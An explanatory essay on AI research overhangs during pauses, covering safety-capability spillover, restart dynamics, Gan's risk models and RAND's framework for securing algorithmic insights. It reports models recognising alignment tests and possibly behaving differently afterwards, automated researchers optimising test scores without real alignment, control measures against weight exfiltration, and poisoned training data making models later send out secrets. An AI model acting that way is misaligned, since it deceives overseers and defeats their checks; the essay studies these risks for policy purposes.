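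A general solution to this problem would also raise capability, because a strong model trained on poor labels would perform closer to its full ability. But the experiment concerned one well-defined problem, and success there does not establish that the method would improve a commercial model. The research process may contribute to capabilities sooner, in a way that a list of the findings would not show. Anthropic now has experience running AI systems that generate hypotheses, write experiments and compare the results, and it could immediately give the same systems a capabilities problem.

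Some safety work seems to have very little spillover. Plan A relies heavily on AI control, which means preventing a system from causing harm even if its goals are bad. Its measures include guarded data centres, connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and searches for storage devices when people enter and leave. A thief who copied the plans for these measures would learn almost nothing about building a better model. A laboratory could therefore shrink its overhang by choosing safety research with less spillover, even with the capabilities share fixed. But control only contains a system, and a developer that wants to trust a stronger one will eventually need research with more spillover.

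### Which kind of research automation speeds up more

The model assumes that automation multiplies all research equally, but Lermen argues that it favours capabilities research. An AI researcher trying to improve a coding model can run the code the model writes and count the successes, and the same count can serve as a training reward. Alignment researchers want to know whether a system is honest or would accept correction, and these properties are hard to define and harder to score. Some alignment questions are also conceptual, such as what a system should do when instructions from different people conflict.

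The scoring problem is worse when a model can recognise a test, because it can behave well during an alignment test and differently afterwards, whereas it cannot fake a correct proof. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, in which measurements of the model's internal activity indicated awareness of being tested in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. An automated researcher that optimised for the score on such a test might produce a model that was better at passing it but not necessarily better aligned.

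In one informal forecast, the author, with help from three AI models, rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, including task length, the quality of feedback and the need for computing power. On a ten-point scale of how easily automation could speed up the work, capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21. The author expects most areas of capabilities research to speed up tenfold before safety research does.

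The scores behind the averages overlap a lot. Agent scaffolding scored 7.35 and more efficient training 7.09, but new pretraining algorithms scored only 5.37 because they need so many expensive experiments. Tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and AI control (5.78) both scored higher than pretraining. Alignment theory came last at 4.04. The forecast took about a week, and the author warns that the result is sensitive to the weights, so these numbers are best read as one person's organized opinion.

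The best reply to the pessimistic view is that computing power may limit capabilities research more than safety research. Automation makes research labour abundant long before it makes chips abundant, and in the same forecast safety research depended less on chips. If capabilities researchers spend their days waiting for large experiments, extra AI labour might help safety more. Task length may also favour safety research. A developer that wants to improve a system's performance on week-long tasks may have to wait a week for each test, or find a quicker substitute that predicts the result. Many alignment experiments take minutes or hours and would remain that short. Some also expect research with simple metrics to lose its advantage as AI systems get better at judging work that has no obvious score, but a laboratory could accumulate a large overhang before then.

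There is little direct evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that handing more AI development to AI systems is speeding up the company's work, but that claim covers development as a whole. Fist and Khan report that Anthropic's models also beat people, under a fixed time limit, at making model training faster. Together with the safety experiment, this gives one example of AI outperforming people in safety research and one in capabilities research. Both involved problems with a clear measure of success, while the dispute is mainly about safety problems that lack one.

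The difference would change how much progress a laboratory makes with a given share of its effort. Suppose automated capabilities research adds 4 years of progress per year, as before, but automated safety research adds only 1.5. A laboratory that spends four fifths of its effort on safety gains 1.2 years of safety progress a year and, with the same 10% spillover, 1.12 years of capability progress. The two advance almost equally despite the laboratory's emphasis on safety. It would still be in a much better position than a laboratory that spends four fifths of its effort on capabilities, which would gain 0.3 years of safety progress and 3.28 of capability progress.

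### Whether the two can be kept apart

Some critics reject the division between safety and capability research. They argue that, for many purposes, an AI system that reliably does what people want is a more capable system. Teaching a system to respect human values may also require it to understand human psychology far better, and it could use that understanding to persuade or deceive. On this view, the safety result and the capability gain are the same thing, so k is not small and careful planning cannot reduce it.

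Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, writes that someone who fears alignment research will produce capability breakthroughs can argue that the world should do no traditional alignment research during a pause. On this view, the world should either give up on advanced AI or first find ways to enhance the abilities of human researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict research as well as chips, on the grounds that AI can improve through better algorithms even when its hardware cannot grow. Critics of such a ban reply that it would delay alignment research too.

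Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, disagrees. He regards alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, as the main purpose of restraint. His reason is partly practical. Pauses lasting several decades would be hard to sustain, because governments change and limits on algorithmic research are difficult to verify. If a pause is likely to end anyway, the world will gain little from it without doing alignment research in the meantime.

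The cases of spillover support a position between these two. Feedback training is a safety method that made models much more useful, while guarding data centres is safety work that adds almost nothing to their usefulness. A laboratory can tell safety work from capabilities work in extreme cases like these. But most of the research that would justify building a stronger system lies in between, and its classification would often depend on what somebody later did with the results.

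Anyone trying to enforce a capabilities share would face this problem daily. Gan notes that a rule allowing only safety research requires an observer to confirm that the "safety" computing power is really used for safety research. The volume of output could make that hard. By Lermen's arithmetic, ten thousand AI researchers, each producing a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, would generate about a trillion tokens a day, while a thousand people reading full time could read roughly a hundred million words in a day. AI systems would have to do most of the sorting, and the laboratory's figure for its own capabilities share would be only as reliable as those systems.

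Plan A would have frontier training centres publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* presents this as a way to accelerate safety research. Outsiders could also check whether the work was really about safety, but they would receive any capability gains that came with it. Openness makes most sense where the research yields few such gains or where, as Plan A intends, monitoring keeps nearly all the chips out of covert use.

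### Safety research on stronger systems

Many alignment researchers also think the best safety work needs capable systems. More capable models make better research assistants, and some failures, such as deceptive planning, may not appear in weaker models. These researchers would allow alignment experiments on the most capable models that developers can study at low risk. Sceptics answer that the existing models will already be at the limit of what is safe by the time governments agree to a pause, and that researchers could do much more with those models.

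Plan A is meant to satisfy both groups. It would let capability rise to the level of the best human experts and stop there. The rationale is that such systems would be similar enough to present ones for existing alignment methods to work reasonably well, and that secure data centres could contain them if those methods failed. Researchers could even create misaligned systems on purpose, under tight controls, to see how they behave. Carlsmith similarly prefers restraint at every new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step, over a single long pause.

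Building a stronger system to study also reduces the overhang, because it puts unused results into a running system. Similarly, one argument holds that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, the easy improvements would have run out sooner, later progress would have been slower, and society would have had longer to respond. The person who made this argument did not think it justified faster progress now. A laboratory therefore cannot treat a small overhang as a goal in itself. It could keep the overhang small by finding fewer capability results or by building each one into a system as soon as it works, but only the first approach keeps the actual system weak.

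## What happens when a slowdown ends

If the laboratory that paused for a year starts building again, its engineers use the stored results to design a new system, train it on chips that sat idle or arrived during the pause, and then set it to work on further research. The gains from these stages multiply, but they arrive at different times.

### The order of a restart

Improvements to scaffolding and post-training reach products first, so customers might notice a change in the first month. Developers can't use results about network design or training data until they do a new pretraining run.

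That run can also use far more computing power than the last one. Some of the chips may have sat idle, some may have served customers, and some will be new. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the laboratory has four times as much after a year. If its algorithmic efficiency tripled over the same year, C = A × T gives a system with

3 × 4 = 12

times the effective compute of the old one, or 24 times if efficiency grew sixfold. The two gains multiply because every chip, old or new, runs the better methods. If the stored results overlap as much as the ones that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the totals fall to about 8 and 13.

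A laboratory that had never paused would have made the same gains by then, and probably more, because its AI researchers would have improved along the way. But with an overhang, customers, regulators and safety researchers face a year of change in one or two steps instead of several.

The laboratory can also use part of the gain to train faster. In Forethought's example, a developer could split a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency between a run one third as long and a model ten times larger. With a 12-fold gain, repeating an old three-month run would theoretically take about a week, but in practice it would take longer because each training step needs the result of the one before. A laboratory in a hurry could still train a modest upgrade first and use it to help prepare the larger run.

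Discovery also speeds up as soon as the new system replaces the old AI researchers. Suppose the better methods cut the compute needed to run models by the same factor of three. The same chips then do three times as much research work. If λ is three quarters, to allow for duplicated effort, results arrive about 2.3 times as fast. The laboratory has already made the easy discoveries behind the improvement, so the switch adds labour without making the next idea harder to find.

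OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026, followed by its restrictions on the Astra model, is a small real example of a slowdown. In two weeks, research at the sixfold rate multiplies algorithmic efficiency by about 1.07, and chip growth at Gan's rate multiplies computing power by about 1.05. Even if OpenAI had saved all of this and used it at once, effective compute would have risen by only about 13%, which is too little to distinguish from the ordinary difference between one model and the next, so we can't learn from the episode whether restarts cause jumps. But it suggests that a company is likely to stop one stage of training rather than all research, and that it will find other uses for its chips, so an overhang formed this way would consist mainly of unused results.

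### When each gain pays for the next

After the switch, progress may keep accelerating or slow down again. Forethought distinguishes the two cases by a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research doubles. If A is software efficiency and X is all the research done so far, A is proportional to X^r. For A to double, X must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.

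Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of A also doubles the research they do in a month. The time needed for a doubling therefore changes, from one to the next, by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is greater than 1, this factor is below 1 and every doubling is quicker than the last. In the growth equation used earlier, r equals λ/β, so this is the same condition as λ being larger than β. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent on A.)

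Forethought illustrates the condition with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, they take 3 months and then 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers, it takes 1.5 months. If each doubling after that also took three-quarters as long as the one before, efficiency would become infinite eight months after the start, so some limit outside the model must take over before then.

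The table shows how much depends on r when the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 8-fold gain after 7 months; the next doubling takes 8 more |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | About a 30-fold gain after 10 months |
| 1 | The same | About a 4,000-fold gain after 12 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | The formula reaches infinity after 3.4 months |

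A loop that fails the condition can still produce a large jump. At an r of 0.7, progress slows from the start, yet the laboratory gains about 30-fold in less than a year. Forethought considers this roughly comparable to the current yearly gain from software and hardware combined, but starting from systems that can automate AI research. It concludes that if hardware stopped growing at that point, a year or so of progress at today's pace might still follow, and that anyone planning a pause should allow for this.

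The evidence on r is mixed. For image recognition, Forethought cites an Epoch estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problem. These figures measure efficiency and miss many of the gains from post-training and new abilities, so Forethought raised its best guess to between 1 and 4. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more chips every year, and each increase in computing power may have made possible easy improvements that nobody had looked for.

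A restart falls between those two situations. The laboratory has just gained access to more chips, so methods that help only at larger scale become worth finding, and r could be high for a while. Once researchers have found the easy improvements at the new scale, r would probably fall. Forethought's lower range for r may therefore be too low for the first months after a restart but more accurate for the months that follow.

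These estimates assume full automation, which no laboratory has reached. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also covers partial automation. They multiply three effects: how much extra research effort improves algorithms, how much those improvements raise AI capability, and how much that capability adds to research effort. If the product is greater than 1, acceleration can sustain itself without more people or chips. On their calculation, this requires each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents launched, the gain has been about 9% per point.

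Cunningham and colleagues conclude that present feedback loops are not strong enough but seem to be getting stronger. Their 9% figure is a rough calculation from gains reported among AI engineers, and such reports can be badly wrong in either direction. The figure also describes current models. A paused laboratory might measure a weak loop, restart with a system built with a year's worth of improved methods, and find that the new system contributes far more to research than the old one.

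### What more chips change, and what they leave alone

A fast restart does not necessarily mean the loop has become self-sustaining. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models whether it has with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. This number is the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If it is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, whereas the effect dies away if it is below 1.

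In the simplest version of the model, extra computing power speeds up progress without changing this number. A laboratory that resumes with four times the chips could progress rapidly even as each improvement contributed less to the next. Conversely, just after the number passes 1, the acceleration may be too slight to notice.

Putting stored results to use can change the strength of the feedback. In Burtsev's model, the feedback depends on what share of each improvement gets through testing, training and integration into the next system. While a laboratory keeps its AI researchers on a frozen model, that share is close to zero, however many results they find. A restart restores the feedback by letting the results improve the researchers again. Observers who watched only the rate of discovery during the pause would learn little about how the feedback behaves afterward.

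The loop can also run through several laboratories. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads on average to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain the loop alone, but the two together could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1. A restart at a company that shares its methods, or whose methods others can copy, may therefore affect the field more than one would expect from the company's internal figures.

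Development time limits how fast AI can improve. In Burtsev's model, a reproduction number of 2 allows the effect of an improvement to double at most once per development cycle, however much computing power the laboratory adds. This fits Ord's point about generation time. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate as automation shortens each cycle, settle into a fast but steady exponential when the cycles can get no shorter, and then level off.

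Progress could be extremely fast even without a runaway to infinity. Ord considers a system whose monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30%. If the pattern continued, its capability measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, or more than a thousandfold in a year. The minimum length of a training run therefore gives some protection against a runaway to infinity, but much less against a change that institutions would struggle to handle.

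### A pause that lowers risk because development catches up

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models catching up after a pause and finds that pausing is not dangerous, at least if the pause comes early. It follows one laboratory from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments that, at full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Gan treats these figures as a scenario, not as estimates.

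The laboratory starts by using half its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and the rest for serving customers. Research speed again rises with the square root of computing power, and research is ten times as fast with the AI at the end of the period as with the AI at the start.

Gan separates two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from running a model at all. It builds up month by month, and faster for more capable models. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model, and it depends on how far capability rises but not on how fast. At full speed each accounts for half the danger, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months. Added up over the whole period, a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of catastrophe of

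P = 1 − e^(−H)

so a 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.386.

If the laboratory stops for 12 months at the start and safety research achieves nothing, the wait adds 12 × 0.00235 = 0.0282 to H, because the early model has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month. When development resumes, the laboratory has four times the computing power. It moves through every later level of capability faster and spends less time with the most dangerous models, which lowers H by 0.201. The net change in H is −0.173, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, to about 70%. The figures 0.0282 and 0.201 are cumulative hazards, and reading them as probabilities would exaggerate the effect of the pause.

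Under Gan's formulas, a 12-month pause delays the laboratory's finish by only about five months, from month 18 to about month 23, because the compute overhang shortens development from 18 months to 11. Critics of pauses would call this acceleration the main danger, but it is a benefit in Gan's calculation.

The disagreement depends on how speed affects step hazard. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, as Gan acknowledges it might, the result can reverse. For example, suppose that the step hazard of each unit of progress rises in proportion to speed, and the rest of the model stays the same. The faster development after the pause then adds about 0.29 to H, more than the 0.201 it saves, so the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to about 78%. This version is only an illustration, but it seems at least as natural as Gan's, because developers who advance faster have less time to test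 each model before they build the next.

Two other changes would reverse the result. If computing power did not grow during the pause, the laboratory could not catch up, and nothing would offset the 0.0282. In Gan's scenario, a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because by then the laboratory would be running a dangerous model while it waited.

The scenario leaves out algorithmic overhang because capabilities research stops during the pause. If automated researchers kept collecting results, the restart would be even faster. Under Gan's version of step hazard, the faster restart would appear to reduce risk further, which is a good reason not to apply the result to the laboratory that holds still.

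Safety research matters far more than any of this. If it is as productive as Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, provided that all capabilities computing moves to safety during the pause and development then resumes at its original pace. That 60-point fall compares with one of fewer than 5 points if safety research achieves nothing. Whether a pause is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on what researchers learn during it, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

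### A frozen gap that takes less time to close

A pause by two rival countries creates another problem because the follower can take longer to catch up than its lag suggests. In the example from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to reach a leader that stopped. It advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. Picking up those methods closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress, but there is less to pick up as the gap narrows, so the follower's progress slows.

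When both countries freeze their capabilities, the gap between them stays the same, but their growing stock of chips shortens the time the follower would need to catch up. The table shows how quickly that time falls and how much monitoring would deter the follower from cheating. Monitoring is measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret programme.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Detections per month needed |
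|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

Catch-up time is the warning the leader would have if it detected cheating immediately. It differs from the follower's lag, which does not change, and it does not predict when either country would reach the most advanced AI. In Gan's example, the two countries would pay for at most 0.056 detections a month, because a higher rate would cancel out their gains from cooperating. Catch-up time falls below the required 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the countries have no reason to renew the agreement.

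The date the agreement ends depends heavily on invented inputs. The agreement can last until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but it never starts if monitoring costs twice as much. It ends earlier, in month 10.9, if the response delay is two months or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. If the follower had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start, which is too little time for an agreement at the assumed monitoring cost.

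Catch-up time declines during the pause because computing power keeps growing. If both countries also froze their chips, catch-up time would stay constant throughout the pause. It would also be longer than 12 months, because that figure already counts the chips the follower gains while it catches up. In the model, being overtaken counts as a decisive loss, even if it is temporary. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first, at month 39.6. If all that matters is who reaches top-expert AI first, secret cheating gains the follower much less, and an agreement could survive a shorter warning time.

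The benefit of the pause depends just as much on what happens after it ends. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 24-month pause with safety research reduces this to 7% if the danger ends when the first country reaches top-expert AI. That might happen if the first country can then protect the world from the other's mistakes. If both countries have to finish safely, the pause only reduces the risk to 79%, because the follower eventually has to go through the dangerous period too, and its own safety knowledge grows at half the leader's rate.

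### Whether pauses backfire

Critics can now make a fairly strong case that chips and research results accumulate during a pause, so that when it ends, developers may make years of progress in months. The AI Futures Project has itself warned that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff. Ord argues more generally that when fast self-improvement makes the jumps between models bigger, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A leader that pauses alone also risks losing its lead, and in Gan's example it can wait no more than 12 months before an active follower overtakes it.

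This case assumes that developers will use everything they have as soon as the pause ends. A laboratory could instead restart at a controlled pace. Gan describes a policy in which it spends a year only on safety research and then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed, so that every milestone arrives 12 months late. By then the laboratory has so much more computing power that repeating the path takes only an eighth of it throughout, and the rest goes to safety research. At the fitted productivity of safety research, the probability of catastrophe is 2%, compared with 75% at full speed. If safety research is only about 70% as productive as that, the probability is 8%.

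The drawback is that customers get no service until development finishes at month 30, and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. A less disruptive version uses 7.5 months of preparation and leaves customers with 39% of the computing power afterwards. They then lose 4.1% of the value over five years, and the risk is 8% at the fitted productivity. Pacing a restart therefore need not shut down a business for years, but the less disruptive version has less room for error if safety research goes worse than expected.

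Pacing is harder when the laboratory also has a stock of algorithmic insights. In the earlier example, a year's pause left it with three times the efficiency and four times the chips. If it used only a quarter of the chips, its training compute would return to the old level, but the new methods would still triple effective compute, so it would have to limit both the chips and the methods. To spread the 12-fold gain evenly over a year, it could raise effective compute by about 23% a month and test the system after each step.

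Meanwhile, if new chips and results kept arriving at the old rate, the laboratory would end that year with an overhang as large as the one it started with. A paced restart prevents a sudden jump by keeping the overhang, so the laboratory must keep holding back until it reaches a level where it is willing to stop or catch up. Gan's policy has such an end point because, by assumption, the danger in the model ends with top-expert AI, but a real laboratory might not know where its end point was.

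Competition makes that restraint difficult. The 12-month delay in Gan's policy is as long as a rival is assumed to need to catch up with a leader that has halted. If the rival is closer than that, the laboratory will be under pressure to abandon the schedule and use its whole stock at once.

An international agreement may even depend on the possibility of a quick restart. In Gan's example, each country is deterred from cheating because it expects the other to restart as soon as it finds out. A promise to restart slowly would weaken that deterrent. But a threat to join a race isn't credible if the race is too dangerous. When Gan replaces the example's invented risks with the scenario's own, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. Its threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made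 a race less dangerous. By month 10.4, warning time has shrunk so much that the agreement is no longer worthwhile at the assumed monitoring cost, so the two countries can sustain it for only about four months.

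## How research results leave a laboratory

A laboratory that holds back a year of results, or builds them into its systems at a controlled pace, has to keep rivals from getting them in the meantime. This is harder than guarding a trained model. Model weights are a very large file that a developer can keep on a few protected servers, while an algorithmic insight may fit in a paragraph and exists in code, experiment logs, chat messages and the memories of the people who worked on it.

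The weights of a model with a trillion one-byte parameters fill a terabyte, while a page of plain text takes up about three kilobytes. If the slow connections in Plan A's guarded data centres made stealing the weights take 20 years, sending the page out would still take about two seconds, and an employee could also remember its contents.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, written for RAND, a US research organisation. An earlier RAND study of model weights recommends that developers keep weights on servers and off laptops, even at the second-lowest of its five security levels. That rule would not work for insights, because researchers must read, discuss and change them every day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating insights completely would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

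### What makes a result easy to take

Their analysis uses six properties. Four affect how easily an insight leaks, and the other two affect how much an outsider would want it.

Smaller results are easier to leak. A prompting trick takes a few sentences to explain, while a complete training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorise. But a small insight can be extremely valuable. Participants in the study said that the attention mechanism, the central idea of the Transformer, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The study finds no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a laboratory can't assume its most valuable results are the hardest to steal.

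Access refers to who needs the insight to do their job. A small team may discover a method, but many engineers may need to know it before the company can use it in a large model. Medium refers to the form the insight takes. The same training recipe can exist as code, as a document and as knowledge in its developers' heads, and a thief needs only one of these.

Observability is how much outsiders can learn about a method from the product. Anyone who used an early reasoning model could see the basic idea, but a subtle change to training may leave no visible sign. A method is easier to keep secret if no running system uses it, because rivals can't infer it from a product and a thief can't find it in the current weights. It can still leak through the laboratory's staff, records and computers.

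Transferability is how well an insight works with other models, chips or tasks. A trick that suits only one company's hardware is a less attractive target. Shelf life, which can be weeks or years, is how long an insight gives its owner an advantage before a better method replaces it or somebody else discovers it. Keeping a result in reserve uses up some of its shelf life and gives it more time to leak.

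### Mostly a problem of people and habits

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They also interviewed eight experts at greater length and searched the literature. They identified 44 attack vectors, or ways to obtain an insight without permission, in nine categories. These include software flaws, stolen credentials, surveillance, break-ins, attacks through suppliers and human intelligence, which covers bribery, blackmail and planted employees.

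Of the 44 listed ways an insight could leak, 38 come from the earlier work on model weights. Five of the six additions arise because people can see, hear or remember an insight. They include the risk from former employees, conversations that draw out secrets, and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder.

The experts judged which attacks were feasible for five classes of adversary, ranging from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a top-priority state operation with about a thousand specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. They considered several attacks feasible even for the amateur, including exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and gullible staff. Such attacks succeed mainly because of weaknesses in the defender's people and processes. The experts worried most about spying through human sources, including employees who unknowingly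 reveal too much at a conference.

These ratings are less precise than a five-point scale suggests, because each expert gave only a yes-or-no judgement on each attack and the team converted the combined answers to that scale. A high score therefore shows that experts agreed an attack was feasible, not that it is likely. The team's breakdown of expertise lists three participants under human intelligence and only one under AI research. A group with more AI researchers might have raised different concerns, though it would probably still have agreed that employees can disclose results.

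### Compartments, and what they cost

The study's main recommendation is compartmentalization, which means dividing research so that few people know all of it. A made-up example shows what this can achieve. Suppose 50 people know a laboratory's results and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39% in the first year, rising to 63% over two years. Now suppose the laboratory divides the people and the results into five equal compartments. The chance that something leaks in the first year is still 39%, but each leak reveals only a fifth of the results. The chance that all five compartments leak falls to about one in 125,000. That last figure is far too reassuring for a real laboratory, because a single flaw in a shared computer system could open every compartment at once.

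Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five cumulative security levels, each intended to stop the matching class of adversary. These levels add to the protections that the earlier study recommends for weights.

| Level | Adversary | Examples of added protection | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur with up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection, private test systems | Minimal |
| 2 | Lone professional with up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, exit procedures, informal need-to-know rules | Minimal |
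| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices | Noticeable |
| 4 | State-backed team of about 100 with up to $10 million | Isolated networks, limits on foreign travel, screening at exits | Changes how the organisation works |
| 5 | About 1,000 specialists with up to $1 billion | Security clearances, no remote work, onsite living quarters | Severe |

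Even for level 5, one could plausibly claim only that it would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It would also take years to prepare, since a company would need special buildings, staff with security clearances, and perhaps help from the government.

The experts mostly agreed on security levels 1 and 2, but disagreed about whether the protection from higher levels was worth the disruption. They accepted that strong security would be expensive, and generally accepted that the threat was real. Some ordinary cybersecurity experts doubted the need for measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray electronic signals, but most of the former intelligence staff considered these essential for protection against states.

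At level 5, nobody who works in one of the most sensitive compartments may work in another. This conflicts with the way a laboratory builds a stronger system. Separate teams can hold unused results with little inconvenience, but somebody has to combine the results to find out whether they work together, and more people or agents then know several secrets. A laboratory may therefore be most exposed just before and during a restart.

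### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, was prosecuted for stealing confidential files from the company. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 of them to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department announcement in EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal*. The files covered Google's AI chips, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Some of that software would probably count as algorithmic insight, because it makes AI systems cheaper to train and run. The charges do not describe any secret method for making a model more capable.

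While he still worked at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from the company he founded that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also accused him of having an intern use his Google badge while he was in China, so that he would appear to be at the office.

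In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August, but the theft convictions stand. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that the espionage charges required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and that the judge found the evidence insufficient. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect how serious the theft was.

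There is no clear public evidence that the files helped anyone build anything. At the end of the trial, Ding's lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The court threw out the espionage counts, but it did not have to accept this argument to do so. A former US defence official told The Wire China that Ding had advertised Google's software in China while looking for investment. The files may have helped him impress investors, but that falls far short of reproducing a Google supercomputer.

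In his August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. Perhaps Ding copied the files methodically but planned poorly how to use them.

Google detected the copying and reported it, but Ding still worked there in December 2023, when he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer. That was 19 months after the first upload. A laboratory that took that long to notice a theft could overestimate its lead for more than a year.

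Ding's leak was also unusually visible because he moved more than a thousand files, which investigators could trace. A researcher who describes one good idea to a friend leaves no files to trace, so the lack of prosecutions for such leaks is weak evidence that they are rare.

### New jobs and copied answers

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Ding's indictment as an example of the risk from former employees, although he copied the files while Google still employed him. More typically, a former employee takes no files, but a researcher who joins a rival brings years of experience and may not recognise which parts of it the old employer considers secret. Knowing which ideas failed can also help, because it saves the new employer from repeating the experiments.

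Confidentiality agreements and exit interviews make careless disclosure less likely, but departing employees still remember what they learned. A company would also find it hard to prove in court that a rival benefited from that knowledge. If the rival's next model uses a similar method, the employee the rival hired may have revealed it, or its researchers may have found it independently. Copied files would help show which happened. Without them, a trade-secret suit may depend on what one person remembered and told colleagues.

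Distillation lets a rival train a model on another model's answers without hiring anyone. The Next Web reports that the White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale and has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The accusation does not establish which models improved as a result, or by how much. Developers also routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, so evidence of distillation alone doesn't prove that anyone copied a competitor.

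Researchers with ordinary customer access have extracted the embedding matrices of OpenAI models. These tables of numbers are the part of a model that links pieces of text to its internal calculations. Experts consulted for the earlier RAND study disagreed widely about how plausible such attacks are.

Distillation mostly copies what a model can do, and the copier may never learn how the developer achieved it. It also requires a working model to imitate, so a laboratory's unused results are safe from distillation until the laboratory builds them into a system that outsiders can use. Rivals can then copy some of the new abilities, even if no documents leak and no employees leave.

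### When agents hold the secrets

Automated research could reduce the human risk that worried the RAND participants most, because a small group of supervisors might oversee work that once needed hundreds of researchers. Fewer people would then be able to sell a result or reveal it in casual conversation.

AI agents write down far more than human researchers, who keep part of their knowledge in their heads, including the small adjustments that make an experiment work. One interviewee expected AI researchers to log every experiment along with their reasons. Such a log would help the laboratory, but it would also help a thief, who could get in one download what a rival might otherwise have had to hire several people to learn.

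The size of a large archive offers some protection, since most of the results in it may be worthless. But a thief could use AI to search it, and the laboratory also has to work out which results are valuable. Under the RAND framework, each organisation decides which insights need protection. A laboratory's most valuable finding may look minor in small tests, so the laboratory may guard it too lightly.

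Agents can also make compartments less effective. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may suggest a secret method to an employee who has no permission to see it. An agent that combines results from several teams needs access to all of them, which recreates the single point of failure that compartments are meant to remove. Security staff at leading AI companies also told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that they worry about tampered training data, which could cause a model to behave normally at first and send out secrets later. At level 4, the framework would prohibit AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems.

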